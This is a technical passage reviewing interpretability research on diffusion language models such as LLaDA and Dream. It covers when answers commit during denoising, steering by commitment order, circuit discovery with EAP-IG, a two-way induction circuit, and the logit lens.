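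Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, found that runs are more likely to agree on an answer when it settles early. He used LLaDA and Dream models to generate 20 answers to each question, for a total of 32,000 runs. The timing in a single run predicted whether other runs would produce competing answers with an AUROC of 0.854 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.753 using only the model and dataset. Answers that settled early and were the same in every run could still be wrong. Intervention studies will likely need more repeated runs for questions whose outputs settle late, because those answers vary more even without an intervention.

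A diffusion language model can largely settle a property of the whole text before it commits most of the tokens. Zhou and colleagues gave LLaDA-Instruct tasks such as using certain keywords or writing to a set length. They applied classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by amplifying the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt, and then switched it off partway through generation. Switching it off at a point chosen for each prompt lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points on each of the 13 tasks. At the typical switching point, 70% of positions were still masked in the keyword tasks, 78% in the length task and 55% in the sentiment task.

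When no safe point was found, guidance stayed on to the end. This happened for 4% to 49% of prompts in twelve tasks and for every prompt in the thirteenth. A safe point also does not mean that the outcome is already decided. The average success rate is 80% whether every partial text has an 80% chance of success or four fifths of them are certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail.

### Masking filled positions again

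Lu also tested how much the filled tokens matter by masking a random 20% of them at a chosen step and letting the run continue. Masking at step 0 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and masking at steps 15 to 18 lowered it by up to 11 points. At this peak, nearly all of the drop occurred at the masked positions (10.92 points, against 0.03 at the others). At step 2, most of it occurred at the other positions (2.96 points, against 0.16 at the masked ones).

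The local effect at the peak is weaker evidence about the network than it looks. This sampler never changes a filled token on its own, so once the other positions are filled, masking one word can't alter them, however strongly the network connects them to that word. With about nine masks and 32 steps, most positions could easily have been filled by step 15. The collateral effect at step 2 is more informative because most of the text was still masked.

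The size of the peak is also odd. Masking about a fifth of the positions lowered overall accuracy by 11 points, so accuracy at those positions fell by roughly 50 points. No group in Lu's early, middle and late split was more than 63% accurate, so most of the correct words at the masked positions must have been lost. Yet the model usually saw more of the passage than when it first filled those positions, so it should often have chosen the same word again. Perhaps the sampler's schedule had no fills left for the masked positions. Counting how many were refilled would test this.

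The peak also doesn't always fall mid-trajectory. It came at the last step in a 16-step version, and also in a 32-step version that started with half of each passage masked. With 30% masked, it came at step 10. Lu notes that the initial mask ratio shifts the timing, and his conclusions are limited to one model family and mainly one dataset.

Reopening filled positions can also help. Zhou and colleagues took 396 prompts on which LLaDA-Instruct had failed, returned to an earlier point in the run, masked three filled positions and continued with guidance. The success rate was 23% without reopening and 37% to 41% with it, depending on how they chose the positions. From a later starting point, it was 20% without reopening and 26% to 35% with it.

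Choosing carefully which positions to reopen made little difference. One method estimated each token's effect on $q$ through repeated completions, which took about 100 times as much compute. Another used the model's confidence when it committed each token, which required no extra compute. When reopening a single position, the two methods selected the same one only 14% to 36% of the time but recovered about the same number of failures. The researchers conclude that being able to revise at all matters more than which token the model revises.

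Zhou and colleagues' result is compatible with Lu's. Lu remasked tokens at random, whether or not they were correct, and counted only the original word as correct. Zhou and colleagues remasked tokens in texts that had failed a constraint, which many different texts could satisfy. Researchers can therefore infer little about a token's importance from whether remasking it helps or harms, unless they know how good the run was beforehand.

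### When the answer comes before its reasoning

A masked diffusion model can commit the final answer while the reasoning that precedes it in the text is still masked. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom and colleagues call a response answer-first if the model commits the answer before the median token of that reasoning. They compared LLaDA's usual confidence order with their frontier gating rule, which lets the sampler fill only positions before $f + 16$, where $f$ is the position of the leftmost mask. The weights, the prompt and the number of tokens committed per step stay the same.

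On 1,069 GSM8K questions, gating raised LLaDA's accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5%. It also lowered accuracy under the usual order to 74.3%, while accuracy with gating was 83.2%. With the original prompt, gating corrected 59.5% of the errors in answer-first responses and 16.4% of the other errors. The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish why gating corrected a larger share of the answer-first errors.

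On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 73.9% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first when it had 512 positions to fill. LLaDA typically committed the answer 23% of the way through the run and the reasoning at 50%. Gating raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points with 512 positions, 9.3 points with 256, and only 0.4 points with 1,024. From 256 to 1,024 positions, the share of reasoning written after the answer fell from 80% to 2%. Premature answers thus seem to reduce LLaDA's accuracy most when space is short and the model fills it with text that can no longer change the answer.

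Dream doesn't fit this explanation. It wrote almost none of its reasoning after the answer, yet gained between 2.4 and 5.3 points. Some of this gain came from 54 responses that filled all 1,024 positions and were all wrong. Gating had no clear effect on two programming benchmarks, where the answer can't be separated from the rest of the text.

Gating changes the order of many positions at once, so the researchers also ran a narrower test. They turned 640 GSM8K problems into four-option multiple-choice questions, with 280 positions for reasoning followed by one for the answer letter. In one condition, they blocked the sampler from filling the answer position until step 140. In the control, they instead blocked a reasoning position that would otherwise have committed at about the same time as the answer.

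| Model | Accuracy without a delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped more than delaying a reasoning token in all three models. This is good evidence that the timing of the answer affects accuracy, because both conditions hold back one position for the same length of time. But the control doesn't account for how much each token influences the rest of the text. The answer's timing may matter because the answer concludes the solution, or because it is an unusually influential token.

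Yeom and colleagues also caution that the size of the effect may not carry over to free-form responses, because reserving a position made answers commit much earlier than in ordinary text. Answers committed 2% of the way through LLaDA's run, compared with 23% on MATH-500, and 0.7% of the way through Dream's, compared with 42%. They also note that the wrong options came from unrelated problems and so don't represent typical arithmetic mistakes, and that they couldn't explain why Dream's accuracy was low without a delay.

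A later answer isn't always more accurate. Varying the width of the gate from 1 to 128 positions changed the answer's timing, but accuracy showed no clear trend.

### When the model has to print the answer first

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite layout, in which the prompt asks for the answer above the reasoning. To solve the test problems, a model must find several numbers hidden in a long passage and use them in a formula. Under confidence order, LLaDA on average finished committing its answer at step 10 of 256 for the simplest formula and at step 203 for the hardest. When the researchers forced it to write from left to right, the answers came at steps 10 and 13.

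Forcing left-to-right order lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 47.2%. It also lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 64.0% when the prompt asked for the reasoning first, so about half of the loss could come from the order itself rather than from the early answer. Waiting to answer wasn't enough on the hardest formula, where LLaDA solved only one of 109 problems.

A model's sensitivity to output order depends on its training as well as its sampler. When asked for the answer first on GSM8K, LLaDA lost no more than about 4% of its accuracy, while Dream lost about 46% and the autoregressive Qwen2.5 about 67%. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited its sensitivity from autoregressive training.

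Yu and colleagues find that harder answers commit later, while Yeom and colleagues find that harder problems are more often answer-first, with rates rising from 36.4% to 92.2% across the difficulty levels of MATH-500. Both can be true if a hard problem delays its reasoning even more than its answer. On GSM8K, harder problems had slightly later answers, but the link disappeared once Yeom and colleagues accounted for the timing of the reasoning.

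### Can displayed reasoning explain an answer?

If a model commits its answer first and never changes it, reasoning tokens committed later can't have caused that answer. In the four-option task, LLaDA typically fixed its answer around step 6 of 281 and was right 86.7% of the time. Nearly all of the explanation printed above those answers was generated afterwards, with the answer already visible to the model. The finished text doesn't show this order, so anyone who uses displayed reasoning as evidence of how a diffusion model reached its answer also needs the commitment order.

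The reverse order is less conclusive, because a reasoning token that commits before the answer could have influenced it, but the model may have settled on the answer even earlier. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) gives an example in which the model's answer to an arithmetic problem was fixed at 3 halfway through the run, while the intermediate step "2/2 = 1" was still masked. If a sampler had delayed committing the answer until after that step, the reasoning would have appeared first in the log, even though the model had predicted the answer before the step was committed.

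To test whether a displayed step affects the answer, a researcher could stop the run just before the model commits the answer, replace an intermediate number with a wrong one, and check whether the answer changes to match. Masking the number instead is a useful second condition. If a wrong number changes the answer but a mask doesn't, the model can use the displayed step without needing it.

Yeom and colleagues point out that an early answer isn't necessarily a guess. Each pass processes the whole question and every masked position, so several steps give the model several full rounds of computation before any readable reasoning appears.

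### Steering by choosing what to commit

If commitment order affects the result, it can also serve as a control. In *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, Aigueperse and colleagues choose the next token partly by how well it serves a target such as negative sentiment. At each step they fill every mask provisionally with its top candidate and score the resulting text with a separate classifier. They then delete each provisional token in turn and measure how far the score drops. The sampler commits the position with the highest value of

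$$r_i = \lambda q_i + (1-\lambda)\bar{\Delta}_i$$

where $q_i$ is the model's confidence at position $i$, $\bar{\Delta}_i$ is the drop in score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the usual confidence order. Suppose one token has a confidence of 0.9 and a rescaled drop of 0.1, and another has 0.7 and 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.75$ they score 0.70 and 0.75, so the sampler commits the less confident token first.

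Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 raised the sentiment score from 0.35 to 0.63 in LLaDA and from 0.30 to 0.71 in Dream, with one token committed per step throughout. The method also worked for a target that depends on each input, raising the average probability that a dialogue supports its summary, as judged by another classifier, from 0.31 to 0.54 in LLaDA. The text became somewhat less fluent. Perplexity under a separate language model rose from about 22.5 to 26.6 for the summaries and from 7.0 to 8.0 for Dream's sentiment texts. Committing tokens in random order reduced fluency more and changed the score much less, so departing from confidence order doesn't explain the gain by itself.

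The researchers call their ranking "counterfactual", but it measures only how much a word contributes to a provisional text, by deleting the word from that text. Estimating what the model would write after committing the word would require repeated completions, as in the estimate of $q_t(x)$. A classifier decides which tokens to favour, so the ranking also uses outside information. These results don't identify where the model represents sentiment.

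The number of tokens committed per step is a second control. When the sampler committed one to three tokens at a time, committing more when the classifier's score was high gave the strongest results on the target, while committing more when the model's confidence was high gave the most fluent text. In one benchmark, choosing the order added 48.9% to the running time, compared with 8.5% for adjusting the number of tokens.

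### Masked positions as part of the computation

Positions a sampler hasn't filled yet may also contribute to an answer, because they can exchange information through attention. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried use the term "latent tokens" for positions that take part in a prediction without being filled.

Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver assigns attributes to people from a list of clues, when small models were trained so that each masked position could attend only to visible tokens and itself. A drop makes sense for these puzzles because the value of one empty cell depends on what the other empty cells can hold. But the models with and without this restriction were trained separately, so the drop may partly reflect differences in what they learned.

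A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the weights fixed. It uses another type of model, in which a masked position can attend only to the masked positions placed before it in the input. The researchers could therefore vary the number of latent tokens by moving other masks in front of the one they wanted to predict. On ordinary text, adding latent tokens lowered the perplexity of the generated samples from about 48 to 40, compared with 36.5 for a standard masked diffusion model. Accuracy on the puzzles also rose, except in a model trained on partly filled Sudoku puzzles, which showed no strong trend.

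More masked positions also mean more computation, which could explain the gains without any exchange of useful information. He and colleagues tested this in models that generate tokens from left to right, using Sudoku boards of 36 by 36 cells. Extra masked positions improved the boards when the models had been trained to predict the masked tokens at those positions. When training covered only the next token, extra positions made the boards worse, so the added computation was evidently not enough by itself.

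A larger number of masks can hinder LLaDA. Yu and colleagues found that its predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps with 64 response positions, but took 20 to 87 steps with 256. They changed the length of the response as well as the number of masks, whereas He and colleagues kept the text to be written the same.

These results make masked positions reasonable sites for activation patching. In the four-option task, the answer that LLaDA commits around step 6 might depend on partial results held at the 280 reasoning positions, most of which are still masked. A researcher could replace the vectors at the masked positions with vectors from the same step of a run on a different problem, then measure the answer's probability in the same pass. If the probability changed, the answer would depend on information at positions that contain no words yet. Patching is a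 better first test than blocking attention to the masks, because many masks act as attention sinks and blocking them could disrupt the answer for unrelated reasons.

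## Do circuit-finding methods find the same circuits?

Patching one site at a time shows which parts of a network affect an answer, but not how they work together. A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that can reproduce its behaviour on one task. In small masked diffusion models, researchers have found a circuit that extends a well-known autoregressive circuit to both sides of the masked token. In 7-billion-parameter models, researchers rely on automated scores for a very large number of connections, and those scores are harder to interpret.

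### Ablation and edge scores

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge carries one component's output to the input of a later component. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each one has an edge to every component after it. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The same count gives about 1.59 million for LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads.

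To test a component or an edge, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation with one that lacks the information under study. The replacement can be zero, an average over unrelated inputs (mean ablation) or the activation from a corrupted prompt. Zero is the riskiest choice, because it can break the model even if the component is unimportant.

A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. Hanna and colleagues rescaled the circuit's performance so that 1 is the whole model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts, as in the normalised indirect effect. They looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that contained 1% to 2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of performance.

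Ablating 1.59 million edges one at a time would take 1.59 million passes per prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate all the effects together. It multiplies the change in a component's output between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the loss at the receiving component. This can fail when the gradient happens to be zero on the clean prompt, so Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. They call the method EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

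$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the two prompts' input vectors, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The score estimates how much the loss would change if only this edge carried its corrupted value. Suppose the output of $u$ changes by 2 in one dimension and the gradients at five blends, ending with the clean prompt, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. EAP uses only the last gradient and gives 0, while EAP-IG averages all five and gives $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough.

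EAP-IG works within a single denoising pass without modification. If both prompts have masks at the same positions, interpolating between them changes only the input vectors of the visible words, because a mask has the same input vector in both prompts. But each denoising step needs its own scores, because gradients stop at the sampler. The graph also ignores positions, so an edge between two heads is the same edge whether it carries information from the left or from the right. A diffusion model could therefore keep an inherited edge and use it differently.

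### A two-way induction circuit

Induction is the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After "lamp river seven cloud", a model that reaches "lamp river" again should predict "seven". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes the standard autoregressive mechanism, which needs two attention layers. In the first, a head at "seven" attends to the previous token and copies "river" into the vector at "seven". In the second, an induction head at the repeated "river" attends to "seven", because the vector there now contains "river", and copies "seven" as the prediction. One layer isn't enough because the vector at "seven" has no information about "river" until the first layer copies it there.

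Catruna and Radoi looked for this mechanism in the small attention-only models that also contain the mask-fraction signal. They trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models with one, two and three layers, using the same architecture and data for both and three random seeds for each depth. Each test sequence is 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens, so a model can predict a hidden token only by finding its other copy. The induction score is the increase, in nats, in the correct token's log-probability compared with a sequence without the repetition.

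The one-layer models scored close to zero. In both kinds of deeper model, induction appeared abruptly, after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 of the 250,000 training steps. The two-layer diffusion models reached 4.13 nats when the visible copy came before the masked token and 4.07 when it came after. A score of 4.13 means repetition multiplied the correct token's probability by about 62 on average.

Suppose the visible copy is "lamp river seven cloud fork" and the other copy is "lamp river □ cloud fork". The circuit works as follows:

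1. In layer 0, a previous-token head copies "river" into the vectors at both "seven" and the mask. A next-token head copies "cloud" into the same two vectors.
2. In layer 1, some induction heads use the copied "river" at the mask as a query and find the matching "river" at "seven". Others match the copied "cloud".
3. These heads copy "seven" to the mask, which raises its logit there.

None of these steps depends on which copy comes first. The main difference from the autoregressive circuit is how the query forms. An autoregressive model can make the query directly from the visible token "river". A diffusion model that predicts at the mask must first bring in information from the mask's neighbours, because all masks have the same input vector.

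Catruna and Radoi tested the circuit by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sequences without repetition. They ran this test and the weight analysis on versions of the diffusion models with layer normalisation removed, which scored somewhat differently from the originals. In the two-layer models, which scored 3.54 to 3.88 nats on forward induction, ablating the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.07 to 2.47 and ablating the next-token head lowered it by 1.62 to 2.11. Ablating other heads in layer 0 had a much smaller effect. The two drops can add up to more than the full score because both ablations disrupt the same copying step.

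Catruna and Radoi also found evidence in the weights. For each induction head, they decomposed the attention score between the mask and the correct source into contributions from earlier components. The largest contribution always came from the same layer-0 head supplying both the query and the key. This contribution was between 2.7 and 8.3 logits, and no other reached 2.4. The copying step is less exact. In the one head they examined across the whole vocabulary, attending to a token made that token the top candidate only about a fifth of the time.

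They also tested prompts where the left and right matches supported different answers. For "river □ cloud", for example, the source "river seven brick" matches on the left and supports "seven", while "glove anchor cloud" matches on the right and supports "anchor". The six models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, with a log-probability difference of −0.01 to +0.32 in favour of the left match. When both sources supported the same answer, its advantage was 2.1 to 2.8. Either side can change the answer without the other, since ablating the previous-token head moved the prediction towards "anchor" and ablating the next-token head moved it towards "seven".

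The diffusion models' advantage comes from using neighbours on both sides. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.39 nats with both sides visible and 2.23 with only the left neighbours visible, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive models. The lower one-sided score may partly reflect weaker language modelling, since validation perplexity was 117.5 for the diffusion models and 64.5 for the autoregressive models, although the diffusion figure is an upper bound.

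The circuit also uses more than the two adjacent neighbours. Weaker layer-0 heads attend two places to the left or right, and ablating one of them worsens performance by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. When Catruna and Radoi varied how many neighbours matched the source, the score was 0.03 with none, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two on each side. Adding more had almost no effect.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to LLaDA or Dream, which have MLPs and many more layers. Even in autoregressive models, the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex with size, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Dream may need less rewiring than LLaDA because of its shifted readout. The token to the left of a mask is often visible, and when it is, it can supply the query directly, as in an autoregressive model.

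The two-way circuit also shows why counting shared edges can mislead. A simplified autoregressive circuit has five edges: one from the input to the previous-token head, one from that head to the induction head's key, one each from the input to the induction head's query and value, and one from the induction head to the output. The two-way circuit has five edges on each side, and the query comes from the layer-0 head instead of the input. If a converted model kept its left-hand heads, the two circuits would share four of 11 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.36. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that the model had replaced most of the original circuit, when it had kept four of its five edges.

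### Comparing converted models with their originals

Kong, Lee and Jo, in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used EAP-IG to compare Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. Each diffusion model started from its partner's weights, so an edge in one model corresponds to the same edge in the other. They chose four tasks:

- In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
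- In Greater-Than, the model reads that a film came out in 1975 and gives a later year in which it became popular.
- In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 6 and 8 to make 24.
- In semantic infilling, the model restores a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

In the first two tasks, the preceding text is enough to determine the answer. Kong and colleagues expected a diffusion model to keep more of its inherited circuit on these tasks than on the other two, which require coordination across the whole answer or context on both sides.

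For each pair and task, the analysis covered 500 examples that both models solved, which prevents a model's failures from being mistaken for a different mechanism. This selection also limits Countdown to problems that the autoregressive model can solve from left to right, which perhaps least require a new method.

Kong and colleagues make the same kind of change to the prompts for both models. They change the names in IOI, the reference year in Greater-Than and part of the context in infilling. In Countdown, they raise the target by one and shuffle the numbers, keeping only problems that still have a solution of the same length. For the diffusion models, the clean and corrupted inputs have the same masks, answer positions and denoising schedule. The scores therefore can't result from a difference in mask fraction, whereas those in Guo and colleagues' trace could.

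The number of denoising steps roughly follows the length of the answer. IOI uses one step and Greater-Than uses two. Infilling uses three steps for Dream and four for DiffuLLaMA, while Countdown uses 12 for Dream and 13 for DiffuLLaMA. Kong and colleagues compute EAP-IG scores at each step, average them over the steps and keep the 1,000 edges with the largest absolute scores.

They compare two models' sets by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. They also calculate each set's mean depth, an average of the layer numbers weighted by attribution:

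$$\text{mean depth} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

where $A_l$ is the total score of the components in layer $l$. In the table, the number of shared edges follows from the overlap.

| Task | Models | Edge overlap | Shared edges out of 1,000 | Mean depth, autoregressive | Mean depth, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| IOI | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
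| Greater-Than | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues' working explanation is that the diffusion models keep more inherited circuitry in IOI and Greater-Than, and rely more on early layers in Countdown and infilling.

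### Low overlap, even where the circuit should survive

The overlap figures alone don't cleanly separate the two groups of tasks. On IOI, two thirds of Dream's top edges are missing from Qwen's, and more than four fifths of DiffuLLaMA's are missing from LLaMA-2's. In the Qwen pair, infilling has a higher overlap than IOI, although infilling should have required new circuitry. In the LLaMA pair, Greater-Than's overlap is closer to Countdown's than to IOI's. An earlier version of the paper also compares the 100 highest-scoring components of each model, and their overlap hardly differs between IOI (0.105 and 0.124) and Countdown (0.093 and 0.081).

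These overlaps still far exceed chance. Two random sets of 1,000 edges from LLaMA-2's 1.59 million would share less than one edge on average, so even the 62 shared Countdown edges are evidence of inheritance. But overlap this low is surprising between a model and its own descendant. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues often found overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 between circuits for different tasks, and about 0.4 between close variants of one task. The comparison is loose because their circuits and model were much smaller.

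The measured overlap also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. When Kong and colleagues used a harder IOI corruption that swaps in the other name from the sentence, the overlap between the same Qwen and Dream models rose from 0.193 to 0.390. The mean depths changed much less, to 16.2 for Qwen and 19.1 for Dream.

Circuits can differ a lot even within one model. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found two groups of prompt templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no edges in common. Kong and colleagues give both models the same prompts, but the masks in a diffusion model's input might act somewhat like a change of template. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that drawing new examples of the same task also substantially changed the circuits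 that EAP and EAP-IG produced.

Circuits with different edges can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted separate circuits for common and rare tokens on a copying task in five autoregressive models. The circuits looked different, but the edges from one usually worked for the others. In the four larger models, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. When several routes can carry the same information, a small difference in the input can determine which one the search keeps.

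A transfer test would be more informative than measuring the overlap between circuits. Qwen and Dream have matching components, so a researcher could corrupt every edge in Dream outside Qwen's circuit and measure how much of the performance remains. If most of it remains, Dream can still use the inherited circuit, regardless of how much the two models' circuits overlap. Repeating the extraction on new examples in Qwen alone would show how much two extracted circuits differ without any diffusion training.

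### What the shift in depth shows

Mean circuit depth distinguishes the tasks better than circuit overlap does. On IOI, mean depth is slightly greater in both diffusion models than in their originals, while on Countdown it falls by nearly 12 layers in both pairs. The direction of this shift stayed the same when Kong and colleagues kept anywhere from 50 to 1,000 edges.

Greater-Than's mean depth falls by 4.3 layers in the Qwen pair and 5.6 in the LLaMA pair, so it doesn't fit a two-way split. Some shift towards early layers therefore occurs even when the answer depends only on earlier text. This shift could be a general result of conversion to diffusion, with its size depending on the task.

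The infilling result is less secure. Dream's mean depth was 3.8 with three denoising steps, but in a separate check it was 10.57 with two steps and 10.65 with four. Qwen's was 13.7 in every case. Kong and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. If the larger values are right, the mean depth for infilling shifts by only about three layers between Qwen and Dream, less than it does for Greater-Than, and Countdown is the only task with a very large shift.

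A mean depth of 4.8 could also come from 80% of the attribution being in layer 0 and 20% in layer 24, with none near layer 5. The paper's 30 leading Countdown edges for Dream show a somewhat similar split. Sixteen start in layers 21 to 27, and the other 14 run from the input or layer 0 to layer 0 or 1. The first three edges on the list run from the MLPs in layers 25, 26 and 27 straight to the output. Dream may have added early processing while keeping much of the late processing.

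Qwen's and Dream's lists share 12 edges for Countdown but only three for IOI, the opposite of the published pattern. If the lists contain the 30 highest-scoring edges, the Countdown overlap should be at least $12/88 = 0.14$ when both models keep 50 edges. But the highest value Kong and colleagues give for any number of edges from 50 to 1,000 is 0.041. The lists may follow another ranking, since their heading refers to "source components". The LLaMA lists fit the conclusion, sharing 20 edges for IOI and three for Countdown.

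Observational evidence also supports a distinct role for early layers. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* that attention in shallow layers mainly follows the structure of the text, while deeper layers attend more to its content. Attention patterns alone can't show that the early layers do the planning in Countdown.

### Do ablations confirm the circuits?

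When Kong and colleagues ablated the edges common to both models' sets on IOI, accuracy fell to 28.1%. Ablating an equal number of random edges from outside the common set left accuracy at 92.4%. The inherited edges evidently matter, but the comparison doesn't show that inheritance makes an edge important, because edges that rank in the top 1,000 of both models probably have higher scores than edges that appear in only one set. A fairer control would use non-shared edges with equally high scores.

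Zeroing the highest-ranked attention heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model reduced its accuracy on Countdown from 91.2% to 35.2%. Zeroing equally many random dimensions, or components from layers 16 to 24, only reduced it to 89.4%. This is the best evidence that early layers contribute to the diffusion model's answers, since it doesn't depend on the mean depth.

The result doesn't show that diffusion training created this dependence. Early layers supply information to all later layers, so the same ablation might hurt Qwen or LLaMA-2 just as much. Zeroing could also do more damage early in the network, where more layers remain to receive an unusual input. The late control stops at layer 24, which leaves out the three MLPs at the top of Dream's list. Ablating matching layers in both models of a pair, using mean values instead of zeros, would test the claim more directly.

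Kong and colleagues caution that their 1,000 edges aren't a complete circuit or the smallest faithful one. They use the same number for every model so that differences in set size don't affect the overlap. In LLaMA-2, 1,000 edges are about 0.06% of the graph, far below the 1% to 2% that Hanna and colleagues aimed for in GPT-2 small. A component outside the set may still be necessary, so Dream may still use an inherited edge that is missing from its set.

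### What averaging over steps can hide

IOI takes only one denoising step, so the selected edges describe a single computation. On Countdown, Dream's edge set is an average over 12 steps, so it combines different computations. At the first step, the whole equation is masked and the model has to work out how the numbers fit together. Near the end, with "6 * (8 − □)" and the target of 24 visible, it only has to find the last number.

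Averaging favours edges with a steady effect. An edge that scores 0.60 at one step and zero at the other 11 has an average of 0.05 and ranks below an edge that scores 0.06 throughout, even though the first edge might determine the answer. If the scores are averaged with their signs, an edge that helps at one step and hurts equally at another will average to zero.

Kong and colleagues found that more than 70% of the selected components stayed the same between steps, while the edges varied more. They suggest that denoising mostly changes how information moves among a fixed set of components. If so, the averaged edges may not match the circuit at any single step, which could partly explain a low overlap with an autoregressive model.

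Their own check on Greater-Than is consistent with this concern. Increasing the number of steps from two to four lowered the overlap between Qwen and Dream from 0.290 to 0.168, and with eight steps it was 0.165. With four or eight steps, the overlap on Greater-Than is lower than the overlap on IOI with one step. Dream's mean depth stayed between 14.4 and 14.9, so the number of steps doesn't explain the shift in depth on this task. It may explain part of the gap in overlap between IOI and Countdown.

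Even a separate circuit for each step would leave out the sampler's choice of tokens, which no edge in the graph represents. For Countdown, measuring the mean depth at each step would be a useful start. This would show whether Dream relies on early layers throughout or mainly at the start, when it has to plan the equation before any of it is visible.

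## Do steering directions and sparse features carry over?

Researchers can read what residual-stream vectors contain, or steer the model by pushing the vectors in a chosen direction and see how the text changes. Within one denoising pass, both methods work much as they do in an autoregressive model. Steering is harder to interpret over a whole trajectory, because researchers usually steer at every step and part of the effect then comes from tokens that earlier steering put into the text.

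### Reading a vector and changing it

The logit lens takes a vector from a middle layer and converts it into token scores with the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer. If the vector at the mask in "The capital of Malaysia is □" gives "Kuala" the top score at layer 20, the prediction can be read at that layer. The lens changes nothing in the model, so its evidence is only observational and can't show that later layers use that information.

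A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rebuilds a vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary:

$$h = \text{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the original vector and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. The entries of $h$ are called features, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. Each feature $f$ has a direction $v_f$, a column of $W_D$. If a feature is active mostly on words about sport, the model may represent sport along $v_f$, but this evidence too is only observational. Causal evidence requires replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$, or changing a feature, and measuring the effect on the output.

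Steering adds a direction to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, m\, v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, $m$ is a scale for the sample, and $v$ can be an SAE feature's direction or the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative reviews. If steering changes the text, the direction can influence the output, but the model may not rely on that direction when nobody intervenes.

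### The logit lens over layers and steps

An autoregressive model predicts each token once, so the lens gives one series of predictions per token, ordered by layer. A diffusion model predicts every masked position again at each denoising step, so the results form a surface over layers and steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) computed this surface for LLaDA, Dream, MDLM and SEDD. MDLM and SEDD each have 124 million parameters, with the same architecture and training data but different training objectives.

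Agreement is the share of positions where the top token matches the finished text. The table shows the percentage measured for MDLM in a run of 128 steps.

| Layer | Step 0 | Step 64 | Step 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 11.3 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 37.9 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| 11 (last) | 3.6 | 60.1 | 86.9 |

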